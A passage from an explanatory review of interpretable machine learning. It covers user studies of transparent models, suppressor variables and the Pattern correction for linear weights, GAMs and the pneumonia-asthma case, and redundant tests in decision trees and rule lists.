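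But in this experiment people who saw the coefficients were no worse at correcting the two overpriced apartments (p = 0.34 and p = 0.85). One of the researchers' two possible explanations was anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay near a number already in view. In experiments 1 and 2, people gave their final estimate while their guess of the model's prediction was still on the screen. For those who could simulate the two-feature model well, that guess was far too high. Those who couldn't see the coefficients had often assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, and had guessed lower. In experiment 3 people saw their own first estimate instead.

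If this is right, people failed to correct the model partly because they were good at simulating it. Someone who simulates a model accurately also reproduces its mistakes, and needs another source of knowledge to recognise them as mistakes.

The other idea was that a screen full of multiplications may overload people with information and draw their attention away from the apartment itself. In experiment 3, people priced each apartment before they saw any coefficients, so they had a reason to look at its layout first.

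Experiment 4 tested this idea on 800 people, using only the two-feature model and leaving out the step where people guessed its prediction. Half of them saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. It appeared for apartment 12 and for an even stranger one, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the model priced at $1.14 million. Without the message, people who saw the coefficients again corrected both prices less than people who didn't (p < 0.001). Anchoring on a guess of the model's price therefore can't be the whole explanation, since nobody had made one. With the message, the difference disappeared for apartment 12 (p = 0.996) and was no longer significant for the smaller apartment (p = 0.10). The message also improved people's estimates generally.

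These results are consistent with information overload, but they don't establish it as the cause. The message points out the problem, so it would help anyone who had overlooked it, including someone who had followed the arithmetic, found it correct and concluded that the price was justified. Also, in each half of the experiment, the researchers separately compared people who saw the coefficients with people who didn't, which is weaker than testing directly whether the message reduced the difference between them.

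The paper's practical suggestions are easy to try, whatever the explanation for its results. A system could warn users about unusual cases, ask for their own estimate before showing the model's, and hide the coefficients until someone asks for them.

### Choosing the better of two models

People can use a readable model to decide whether to rely on it at all, as well as to catch a single bad prediction. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked 796 people on Mechanical Turk which of two models would predict Airbnb prices more accurately. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The researchers tested both on New York listings, where the New York model was more accurate, so the New York model was always the right answer.

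Each person made ten comparisons. Each comparison showed both models' predictions for one listing, the size of each error, and a bar chart of each model's most important features. One group saw the weights of a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty that keeps its weights small. A second group saw the weights of a lasso, whose penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. A third group saw scores from SHAP, a post-hoc attribution method based on the Shapley value, for a black-box model. The last group saw random numbers as a placebo.

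The researchers also varied the data. The "dense" version had 19 numerical features. The "sparse" version added eight features, mostly categorical ones such as the type of room. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| What the bars showed | Dense data | Sparse data | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge weights | 55.1 | 46.7 | 50.9 |
| Lasso weights | 54.1 | 54.3 | 54.2 |
| SHAP scores | 52.6 | 69.5 | 61.6 |
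| Random numbers | 49.5 | 60.2 | 54.8 |

Overall, people shown ridge weights did about as well as a coin toss, and slightly worse than people shown random bars. But ridge had the highest score on the dense data and the lowest on the sparse data, where SHAP was well ahead. A statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between listings gave the same pattern. The number of features in the chart had no detectable effect, although Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had found that fewer features made a visible model easier to simulate.

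Random bars contain no information, yet the group shown them scored 60.2% on sparse data. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people chose the model with the smaller error on the listing in front of them, although the instructions warned against it. That strategy gives the right answer for five of the ten dense listings and six of the ten sparse ones, very close to the random group's scores. The researchers say confirming this would take another experiment.

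The choices also weren't equally difficult. For ridge on dense data, the two models' accuracy scores on the test listings were 0.448 and 0.440, so there was almost no difference to detect. For SHAP on sparse data, they were 0.648 and 0.286. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that SHAP explains models better than ridge weights do. The result for ridge on sparse data is harder to dismiss, because the gap was substantial (0.606 and 0.463) and people who could see both models' actual weights still chose the worse model more than half the time.

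Dinu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only whether a novice can use a ranked list of important features to tell which of two models is more accurate. They also found that the particular listing affected success more than nearly everything else they varied, so it is risky to generalise from any small set of examples.

### Where simple models helped

Simple models have done best in experiments where people had to work through a calculation. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple arithmetic check and said they had really tried. Each person worked out the output of a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, then had to say what the output would be if one input changed slightly, without redoing the calculation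 on a fresh worksheet.

On the first task, 77% were correct for the tree, 64% for the logistic regression and 60% for the network. Guessing would give 50%. On the "what if" question, 77% were correct for the tree, 62% for the logistic regression and 54% for the network, which is not distinguishable from guessing. For the network, 36% got both answers right, compared with 64% for the tree.

This result supports the usual ranking, and it comes from comparing different kinds of model, which the apartment experiments did not do. But logistic regression was not significantly easier to simulate than the network. People were given both as worksheets of multiplications and additions, while the tree was a diagram they could follow by comparing numbers, so the tree's advantage may come partly from needing less arithmetic. The models also had only two to five inputs, because a pilot study showed that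 ten would take too long.

People consistently failed on the largest networks, which needed more than 100 operations, and some spent over half an hour on a simulation. Nobody saw a logistic regression or a tree of that size, so it is hard to tell whether the size of the networks or the type of model caused the failures. Slack and colleagues also chose data so simple that every kind of model could classify them perfectly, which means the experiment can't show whether people would have noticed a wrong prediction.

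Slack and colleagues cite six experiments on decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules, that Lage and colleagues ran with a total of 900 people. More complicated rules slowed people down but did not significantly affect their accuracy.

People's ratings also favour short models, though not necessarily fully transparent ones. In *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) asked 57 students how easy several models were to understand. They rated a linear model with 14 features as harder to understand than a model with six readable terms and a black-box term that supplied 10% of the prediction. Ratings fell when the black-box term supplied 40%. The differences were small, and the study did not test whether the students could use the models they rated highly.

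A simple model might still help if people are more willing to use it, since participants in the apartment experiments predicted ordinary prices better with any model than with none. However, *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (2020) concludes that people are unlikely to adopt interpretable models that lose too much accuracy. The participants in its experiment, mostly students, chose between a black box and a readable rule that was less accurate by varying amounts.

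In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues tested whether people would choose to use a model. They asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals, with a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy. The model was a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature, so people can see, for example, how rentals rise and fall with temperature. Half of the participants saw the curves. Among the 180 who had to decide in advance whether to use the model, 63.9% of those who had seen the curves chose it, compared with 60.2% of the others. The difference was not significant (p = 0.72).

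Average error across all participants was 108.8 bikes with the curves and 115.9 without them. The difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.09), but the curves may still have helped. The error was lower with them in every version of the task, and Bohlen and colleagues calculated that they would need 1,289 people to detect an effect of this size reliably. Participants also saw the curves only once, before they knew they would have to choose. Letting people adjust the predictions by up to 50 bikes had a much clearer effect, raising the share who used the model from 51.1% to 73.9%.

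A model's presentation can greatly affect how well people understand it. *SimXAI* (2026) reports on an addition to TalkToModel, a conversational system that answers people's questions about a model. In 30 sessions, the addition raised the share of questions about the model that people answered correctly from 53.3% to 84.1%. An experiment that compares a well-drawn tree with a badly laid-out network may therefore mostly measure the effect of layout.

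Simulation is still a common way to measure understanding. In an experiment in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people studied 20 examples with feedback and then predicted how an AI would classify 20 more. The main outcome was how often their predictions matched the AI's classifications. This is a reasonable way to measure whether people can anticipate a model, but the apartment experiments give a reason not to use it to measure whether they can supervise one.

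### What lay participants can show

The apartment experiments are strong evidence on a narrow point, enough to refute the general claim that people who can read a model are better at catching its mistakes. The researchers assigned people to groups at random and gave them the same prediction for apartment 12, so the difference in their corrections must come from the display or from chance. The difference recurred in two further experiments. Experiment 3 also shows that the harm can be avoided, since it disappeared when people thought about the apartments first.

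The experiments are much weaker evidence about professionals. Participants received a flat fee regardless of accuracy, and they had known the formula for only a few minutes. A property valuer who had used it for a year would probably have learned to distrust it on apartments with many bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that results might differ for experts, other kinds of model, or fields such as medicine. The later studies don't fill this gap, because Dinu, Slack and Bohlen and their colleagues also recruited members of the public online, and Wang and colleagues surveyed students.

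The kind of mistake also matters. All the test apartments had the same fault, too many bathrooms, and to see it a person had to compare the formula with a feature that the two-feature model didn't use. Other faults, such as a weight with the wrong sign, might be easier to find in the coefficients, though signs can mislead too. The eight-feature model had a negative weight for the total number of rooms, which looks like an error but only compensates for the overlap between that number and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms.

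The best evidence that experts benefit from a readable model is the researchers' own experience. They needed apartments that the model would overprice, and they identified the right kind from its coefficient for bathrooms, which they note would have been harder with a black box. They had statistical training, plenty of time and a reason to look for a weakness, and they could study the whole formula before thinking about any particular apartment. Participants saw the same $350,000 bathroom coefficient, but their task was to price one apartment after another.

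## Reading the weights of linear and additive models

A weight in a linear model is the amount the output changes when one input increases by one unit and the others stay the same. The apartment model added $350,000 to its predicted price for every bathroom, and anyone who saw the formula knew that. But an owner who installs a second bathroom might not be able to sell for $350,000 more, because apartments with extra bathrooms may also differ in ways that the formula leaves out. What people can learn about apartments from the weight depends on how the data arose. Much of the dispute over whether linear models are interpretable comes from confusing what a weight shows about the model with what it shows about the world.

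### A weight on a feature that predicts nothing

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give an example that is small enough to work through by hand. The target z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a model has to guess it from two features:

x₁ = z + h₁

x₂ = h₂

Here h₁ and h₂ are random noise with bell-shaped distributions around zero. They are correlated with each other, but neither depends on z, so someone who guesses z from x₂ alone will be right half the time. Haufe and colleagues illustrate this with variances of 0.8 for h₁ and 0.5 for h₂. Suppose also that the correlation between h₁ and h₂ is 0.8.

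With x₁ alone, the best rule is to guess +1 whenever x₁ is positive. The rule fails only when the noise exceeds 1 in the wrong direction. The noise has a standard deviation of √0.8, or about 0.894, so 1 is about 1.118 standard deviations, and the rule is right 86.8% of the time.

Adding x₂ helps because it gives a clue to the noise in x₁. The covariance of the two noises is 0.8 × √0.8 × √0.5, or about 0.506. Dividing by the variance of x₂ gives the best linear estimate of h₁, which is 1.012 × x₂. The model can subtract that estimate:

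x₁ − 1.012 × x₂

This leaves z plus the part of the noise that cannot be predicted from x₂. That remaining noise has a variance of 0.8 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.288 and a standard deviation of 0.537, so an error now occurs only when the noise exceeds 1.863 standard deviations, and accuracy rises to 96.9%.

Only the ratio of the two weights matters for the guess. Haufe and colleagues scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1, which gives 0.703 for x₁ and −0.711 for x₂. So x₂, which has no information about the target, has a slightly larger weight in absolute value than x₁.

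For example, if x₁ is −0.2 and x₂ is −1, a guess based on x₁ alone would be −1. But x₂ indicates that the noise in x₁ is probably about −1.01. Without that noise, x₁ would have been about +0.81, so the better guess is +1.

The weight on x₂ can be as large as we like. If h₂ had a variance of 0.05 instead of 0.5, x₂ would have 3.2 times the weight of x₁, with the same accuracy. Part of this effect comes only from the features' units, and people usually remove that part by dividing each feature by its standard deviation. After this rescaling, x₂ in the original example would still have just over half the weight of x₁.

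### Suppressor variables

Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable. It has no relation to the target but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) cites work on suppressor variables from 1941.

Haufe and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model can predict the disease better by giving age a weight that corrects each blood pressure reading. If blood pressure normally rises with age, that weight will be negative, and a doctor who reads it as a medical finding will wrongly conclude that the disease is rarer in older people.

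Testing what happens without the feature doesn't reveal the mistake. Removing x₂ from the worked example reduces accuracy from 97% to 87%. Shuffling its values among the cases, a common test of importance, reduces accuracy further, to about 81%, because the model now subtracts noise from another case. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) showed mathematically in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* that such tests assign importance to suppressors. The tests correctly show that the model needs x₂, but they can't show whether it needs x₂ for information about the target or for removing noise.

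Sparsity doesn't exclude suppressors either. A lasso drops a feature when it improves the fit by less than the penalty on its weight. Since x₂ adds ten percentage points of accuracy, a lasso with any moderate penalty will keep it. Haufe and colleagues agree that a sparse model leaves people with fewer features to investigate, which is an advantage.

The example also raises doubts about what it means for a model to "use" a feature. In a simpler version, x₁ = y − x₂, where y is the target and x₂ is statistically independent of it. The best model adds the two features and recovers y exactly. It gives x₂ a weight of 1, even though its output is independent of x₂.

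This matters when people check a model for discrimination. If an employer's aptitude test scores women five points too low, although men and women do the job equally well, a model can make fair predictions by using a weight on sex to add the points back. An auditor who objects to that weight and deletes it will make the predictions unfair. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about hiring, noting that a weight on a protected attribute may mean that the model exploits the attribute or removes its influence.

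Wilming, Budding and colleagues conclude that such examples refute the common view that linear models are easy to interpret. The examples do show that a large weight need not mean a strong association with the target. But because the model is linear, we know exactly what it does with x₂, which is to subtract 1.012 × x₂ from x₁.

Suppressors are also no reason to prefer a neural network. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) presents a problem in which the answer depends on whether two hidden signals have the same sign. Two of the features each contain one signal plus a disturbance, and the third contains only the disturbance. The best classifier is nonlinear and still has to use the third feature to cancel the disturbance. A network that solved this problem would therefore use the same suppressor, but no visible weight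 would show how. LIME and gradient methods generally assign importance to that feature too.

### Weights that change sign

Suppressors are an extreme case of what happens whenever features are correlated. Suppose a linear model has two features, and all variables have been rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. If r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of the features with the target, and r is their correlation with each other, then least squares gives

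weight of feature 2 = (r₂ − r × r₁) / (1 − r²)

In an invented example, rent has a correlation of 0.8 with floor area and 0.6 with the number of rooms, and area and rooms have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. In a model with rooms as the only feature, the weight on rooms is 0.6. Adding floor area changes that weight to (0.6 − 0.72) / 0.19, or about −0.63.

Both weights are correct. Flats with more rooms cost more, but among flats of the same size, those with more rooms cost less, perhaps because the rooms are cramped. A landlord deciding whether to put up a partition wall should look at the second weight, though it may mislead if flats with many small rooms tend to be in worse buildings. Setting r₂ to zero in the formula gives a suppressor, a feature that has no weight alone but gets one when a correlated feature is added to the model.

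In *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025) call a feature like the number of rooms a negative suppressor, because it is somewhat informative but the model uses it in the opposite direction. They found an example in a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients. They also cite a case in which a high body mass index appeared to lower the risk of diabetes until researchers accounted for the causal relations between the features.

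Correlation also makes weights less stable. If two features have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of each estimated weight is 1 / (1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3, times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. A new sample of flats might therefore produce quite different weights, while the predictions hardly change.

### The Pattern correction

In 2014 Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction, now called Pattern, for people who want to know which features are associated with the target. It replaces the weight of each feature with

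Cov(feature, output) / Var(output)

where Cov is the covariance and Var the variance. In the worked example, the covariance of x₂ with the model's output is 0.703 × 0.506 − 0.711 × 0.5, which is zero apart from rounding. For x₁ it is 0.703 × 1.8 − 0.711 × 0.506, or about 0.91. Pattern therefore correctly rejects the suppressor.

Pattern does this by measuring something different from the weights. Someone who wants to predict what the model will do if x₂ changes and x₁ doesn't still needs the weight of −0.711. Like the observational attributions in the gene test, Pattern can assign importance to a feature that the model ignores. It also requires the data, so a person who has only the formula can't calculate it. This part of the interpretation therefore doesn't come from the model's transparency.

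### Generalized additive models

The GAM, the kind of model that predicted bike rentals in the experiment by Bohlen and colleagues, replaces the linear model's straight lines with curves. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the usual form is

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

where b is a constant and each f is a curve that training fits to the data. The left-hand side is called the log-odds.

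A plain GAM can't represent interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* (Kacprzyk and van der Schaar, 2024) tested this on data generated from physics formulas. For the distance between two points, a GAM explained 23% of the variation, compared with 99% for a black-box model made of many decision trees. Adding terms for pairs of features raised the GAM's figure to 97%. For a formula for radiated power, pair terms raised the GAM's figure from 44% to 84%, still well short of the black box's 99%. Pair terms also make the model harder to read, because each one needs a coloured map instead of a curve, and a feature's own curve no longer shows its whole effect.

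### The pneumonia case

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a medical project of the mid-1990s. It aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

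Another program in the project learned if-then rules, which were less accurate but easy to read. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Rich Caruana recounts in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the researchers asked the doctors about this rule, and the doctors thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. They considered asthma so dangerous in combination with pneumonia that patients with both usually went straight to hospital, and often to intensive care. This treatment worked well enough that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner.

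A hospital that relied on this pattern to decide whom to admit would send people with asthma home without the treatment that had kept their risk low.

Nobody had looked inside the neural networks, but the researchers assumed that these models had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew several ways to remove this pattern, such as retraining without the asthma feature. They rejected the networks because they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody knew about. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing just one weight.

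Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained a GAM on data from 14,199 patients in the same project. The model had 46 curves, one per feature, plus ten terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees. The earlier neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so the GAM came close to matching them.

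The curves are easy to use once one knows that they are in log-odds. The average risk of death was around 10%, which is −2.2 in log-odds. If everything else is average, being 86 years old adds about 0.35, which raises the risk from 10% to about 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1, which raises the risk from 10% to at least 23%.

The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project hadn't noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier and more aggressive treatment, and recommended investigating both terms. The heart rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, which revealed a gap in the data. No patients had recorded values in that range, apparently because whoever recorded the data had entered every normal heart rate as zero.

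Reading the model exposed suspicious patterns that an accuracy test would never have revealed, since the asthma rule makes predictions on this kind of data *more* accurate. It also showed which term to repair, and because the model adds its terms, someone can delete or redraw that one without changing the rest.

The term for asthma would look the same if asthma really protected people from pneumonia. Doctors could tell it was wrong because they knew that asthma doesn't protect people and that hospitals give these patients extra care. A correct value can't be read from the model either. Finding one would require data on people with asthma who didn't receive the extra care, and Caruana points out that collecting such data would be unethical, so whoever redraws the term has to use medical judgement.

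This kind of checking works best for patterns that surprise the reader. The model also learned that cancer raises the risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues readily thought of several reasons for this. They would probably have accepted a mistaken curve if it matched medical expectations.

The GAM consists entirely of its 56 terms, so someone who has looked at all of them has seen the whole model. This is a real advantage over a neural network, which can combine features in any way. Researchers could probably have found the asthma pattern in a network too, by switching the asthma input on and off for each patient and watching the predicted risk. Repeating this for all 46 features would not have taken long. But testing features one at a time might miss a pattern that affects only, say, pregnant women with a low temperature.

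Additive models become harder to inspect in full as they grow. Caruana and colleagues trained a generalized additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms, so they didn't try to examine all of it. They showed the six terms that added most to the predicted risk for each of three patients, which explains individual predictions but doesn't provide a way to search for unknown faults.

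Whether the asthma term is a fault depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022) calls the unedited model correct for actuarial use. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they normally receive, and people with asthma do die less often under that care. The model gives a doctor the same prediction, but a doctor deciding whether to provide that care needs to know what would happen without it.

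### Equally accurate models with different curves

Caruana and colleagues examined curves from one training method. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020), which Caruana co-wrote, compared several methods. On ten datasets, the four best had average AUCs within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but their curves often differed.

The most troubling example involves COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in Florida that researchers often use to study racial bias. Race had a strong effect on the predicted risk of reoffending in a model that fits smooth curves called splines. It had almost no effect in a model that builds its curves from small decision trees and at each step updates the curve for the most useful feature. The two models predicted about equally well, with AUCs of 74.3% and 74.5%. Someone who saw only one of them would form a confident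 and possibly wrong view of whether the data contained racial bias.

Chang and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to sparsity. A method that favours a few strong features can shift the effect of race onto other features that correlate with it. The curve for race then looks flat even though the model is still biased. Such methods can also fit small groups poorly. On US census data, the sparse method's prediction error was 5% higher overall than that of a similar method that works through all the features in turn, but 19% higher for the smallest racial group. That group had only 271 people, so the exact figure is uncertain.

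The smoothness of a model's curves also affects how well they show risk. One intensive care dataset included a measure of how well patients' lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Staff usually don't take this measurement in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data filled in the missing values with the average, 332. Methods that allow sudden jumps showed a sharp drop in risk at exactly 332. Splines can't change that abruptly, so they spread the drop over a wide range and underestimated the risk of patients whose actual measured values fell in that range.

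Chang and colleagues prefer tree-based GAMs, largely because these models detect such irregularities. In the same data, the tree-based curve for blood pressure dipped near 175, 200 and 225. They attribute the dips to doctors treating patients more aggressively above these thresholds. This explanation is plausible and resembles the asthma story, but another of their tests weakens it. They kept the real patients' features, replaced the outcomes with ones generated from a smooth curve, and trained the models again. The tree-based methods still produced a jump at 225 and a drop at 175, although the smooth curve had neither. Some of the apparent treatment effect may therefore come from the training method.

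Each of these curves exactly describes its own model. Anyone using them to learn about patients or defendants would at least want to check whether other methods produce the same pattern. Such agreement still doesn't prove a cause, since the rule learner, the logistic regression and the GAM all associated asthma with lower risk.

Suppressors can also produce misleading curves in GAMs, so Clark and colleagues extended Pattern to these models as PatternGAM. The method fits a logistic regression whose only input is the GAM's curve for one feature, then multiplies the whole curve by the fitted coefficient. This coefficient is near zero for a suppressor, which flattens the curve, and negative for a negative suppressor, which turns the curve upside down. Clark and colleagues report that PatternGAM did significantly better than popular attribution methods on artificial images in which they knew the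 informative features.

A single multiplier can flatten, stretch or flip a curve, but it can't remove a false dip at 225. It wouldn't remove the asthma rule either, because PatternGAM only rejects features that aren't associated with the outcome, and people with asthma did die less often in these data. Finding the reason for that association requires other information.

### Whether linear models deserve special treatment

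Salih and Wang (2024), in *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?*, argue that, for interpretability, people should treat linear models the same way as complex ones. They run no experiment, so their case rests on eight objections to the usual view that linear models are interpretable.

Three of Salih and Wang's criticisms of linear models are mistaken. Linear models can explain individual predictions, such as a rejected mortgage application, although Salih and Wang claim they can't because a weight is an average over everyone. Chen and colleagues explained such predictions for loan applicants by calculating interventional attributions. Similarly, the rent formula subtracts 120 for size from the rent of a flat that is ten square metres smaller than average. Logistic regression with two classes also shows what a feature contributes to each class, which Salih and Wang deny,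 because whatever the feature adds to the log-odds of one class, it subtracts from the log-odds of the other. Finally, dividing a weight by the feature's standard deviation recovers the units that they say rescaling destroys. If the standard deviation of floor area is 20 square metres, a weight of 240 per standard deviation is 12 per square metre.

Their objections about correlated features and background variables such as age and sex are much stronger. People usually interpret a weight as if all the other features stayed constant, which rarely happens in real data.

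A straight line can misrepresent a curved relationship. For example, hotel bookings in a tourist city may rise with the temperature until midsummer heat and then fall. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, point out that the best-fitting line for such a relationship can change whenever the range of inputs changes. A model trained on cool days would have a positive weight on temperature, and one trained on very hot days would have a negative weight. A generalized additive model (GAM) largely solves this problem.

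The remaining objections concern uncertainty and fairness. People misread confidence intervals, which describe the uncertainty of a weight and don't guarantee that a prediction is reliable. A linear model can also be unfair to minorities, but that is a defect in its results, and people may still understand the model well.

Salih and Wang concede that all their points could apply to any machine learning model. This undermines their recommendation, because problems that linear models and neural networks share can't cancel an advantage that only linear models have. A person can state exactly how a linear model's output responds to any change in the inputs, for every possible case, which nobody can do for a large network. Salih and Wang are nearly right about what a model reveals about the world, since interpreting a weight takes as much background knowledge as interpreting any other evidence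 from the same data.

Their proposed remedy, post-hoc methods, doesn't help much. They call these methods indispensable for showing how features contribute to each class, but Haufe and colleagues note that gradient-based methods return the weights when applied to a linear model, so the suppressor in the worked example would get the same −0.711.

Lin and colleagues defend linear models for their reliability in new settings, not their readability. A flexible model may learn thresholds and interactions that hold in one hospital and fail in the next, while a linear model can't learn them. For a simple case in which the inputs and the linear part of the relationship are the same in both hospitals, they prove that the flexible model has the larger squared error in the new hospital if less than half of its nonlinear pattern carries over. They add that a linear model can also fail in a new hospital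 when the unstable relationship is itself linear. The asthma weight in the 1990s logistic regression reflected such a relationship, which would have stopped holding as soon as hospitals stopped admitting people with asthma.

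## Decision trees and rule lists

To use a decision tree, a person answers the question at the top, follows the branch for that answer to the next question, and continues until a branch ends in a prediction. People usually take this path of questions and answers as the explanation, with good reason, because every case with the same answers gets the same prediction. A path also tends to be short compared with the full list of features. However, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) show in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that many paths include questions whose answers are not needed to guarantee the prediction.

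### Tests that make no difference

One example is a tree, fitted to the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, that predicts rearrest from a person's age, number of prior offences and whether they have a juvenile record. It predicts rearrest for anyone with more than three prior offences. Among the others, it predicts no rearrest for people over 25 and rearrest for younger people with a juvenile record. For younger people without one, the prediction depends on whether they have at least two prior offences.

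For a 20-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile record, the decision path tests all three features and ends in a prediction of rearrest. A juvenile record would have led to the same prediction one step sooner, so this person's age and prior offences are enough to determine it.

A *sufficient reason* is a set of feature values that fixes the prediction whatever the other features are. If f is the model and v is the case to be explained, a set S of features is sufficient when, for every possible input x,

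if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S, then f(x) = f(v)

Researchers usually also want the set to be minimal, so that leaving out any one feature would break the guarantee. The table compares each path in the tree with a minimal sufficient reason.

| Path | Prediction | Sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 priors | Rearrest | More than 3 priors |
| At most 3 priors, over 25 | No rearrest | At most 3 priors, over 25 |
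| At most 3 priors, 25 or under, juvenile record | Rearrest | 25 or under, juvenile record |
| 2 or 3 priors, 25 or under, no juvenile record | Rearrest | 2 or 3 priors, 25 or under |
| 0 or 1 prior, 25 or under, no juvenile record | No rearrest | 0 or 1 prior, no juvenile record |

Three of the five paths test an unnecessary feature, a different one in each path. The reasons in the table use the ranges from the path, which are more informative than one person's exact values. These ranges could be wider still, because two or *more* prior offences always lead to a prediction of rearrest for people aged 25 or under, but Izza and colleagues leave that extension to future work.

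The idea also works for numerical predictions. Marques-Silva's *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) treats two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen amount. The rent formula from earlier gives 680 for a flat of 50 square metres, four kilometres from the centre. If all the flats are within eight kilometres of the centre, the formula gives between 560 and 800 for any flat of that size. Someone who accepts a difference of 120 can treat floor area alone as a sufficient reason for the prediction.

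### How common the redundancy is

Izza and colleagues prove that for some problems, no training procedure can produce a tree without idle tests. Their proof uses a function that outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, like an alarm that sounds when any of ten sensors detects smoke.

A tree that is right in every case has to begin by testing one of the ten sensors. If that sensor detects smoke, the alarm sounds and the path ends. Otherwise, the tree has to test the remaining nine one at a time until it finds one that detects smoke or has tested them all. When only the last sensor detects smoke, the path contains ten tests, although that sensor alone is a sufficient reason for the alarm. Reordering the sensors only changes which one comes last. With m sensors, this path has m tests when one would be enough, so the redundancy grows in proportion to the number of features.

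The rule is simple enough to state in a sentence. The redundancy comes from the tree format, in which every case starts with the same question even if the answer matters only for some cases.

Izza and colleagues measured how often this happens by training trees on 67 public datasets with two tools. One, from the company Interpretable AI, is designed specifically to produce readable trees, and the researchers limited its trees to six levels. On average, 32.1% of the paths in these trees contained at least one redundant feature. The figure was 46.9% for the other tool, ITI, which produced deeper trees on average. Results varied widely between datasets. Interpretable AI's tree for a dataset about cars had redundant features on 86% of its paths, while its tree for handwritten digits had no redundant features on any of its 61 paths.

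One path in a deep decision tree for thyroid disease contained 40 tests, but its minimal sufficient reasons contained only five or six features. This is partly because deep trees often test the same feature several times.

Some newer tools search for a provably optimal tree, the one with the best balance between errors and size, but their trees also contain redundant paths. In four published trees from two such tools, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant. One of the four is the COMPAS tree. Another predicts the outcome of tic-tac-toe positions, and one of its paths tests five squares when two are enough. Four trees are a small sample, but optimisation can't be expected to help much, because even the smallest correct tree for the smoke alarm problem contains redundancy.

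### Removing the redundant tests

A short procedure removes the redundant tests from a path. It takes the features on the path one at a time and lets each vary freely, following every branch wherever the tree tests that feature. If this leads to a different prediction, the feature stays in the explanation; otherwise the procedure drops it for good.

For the 20-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile record, varying the number of offences can change the prediction from rearrest to no rearrest, so that feature stays. Age stays too, because the prediction for people over 25 with two offences is no rearrest. Varying the juvenile record never changes the prediction, so that feature can be dropped.

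The algorithm runs in polynomial time, since the work for one path grows at most with the size of the tree times the number of features. Cleaning up a whole tree took 0.06 seconds on average for Interpretable AI's trees, which had taken 70 seconds to train, and 0.29 seconds for ITI's. The result is minimal, though another sufficient reason may be shorter. Finding the shortest is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

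### Rules that begin with "otherwise"

A rule list, also called a decision list, is a series of if-then rules that a person tries in order until one applies. Each rule looks like a complete explanation, but every rule after the first begins with an unstated "otherwise". Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, gives an example with six yes-or-no features, which we can call A to F. The list begins:

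1. If A and C, predict 1.
2. Otherwise, if B, D and F, predict 0.
3. Otherwise, if C but not A, predict 1.
4. Otherwise, if D and F, predict 0.

Suppose B, D and F are true and the other features are false. Rule 2 applies, so the prediction is 0. The truth of B, D and F isn't sufficient to explain this prediction, because if A and C had also been true, rule 1 would have applied and the prediction would have been 1. An explanation must therefore also rule out rule 1, for example by including the fact that C is false.

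When C is false, neither rule 1 nor rule 3 can apply. If D and F are also true, either rule 2 or rule 4 predicts 0, whether or not B is true. The sufficient reason is therefore "D and F, but not C". The printed condition of rule 2 includes B, which is unnecessary, and omits a feature that is needed.

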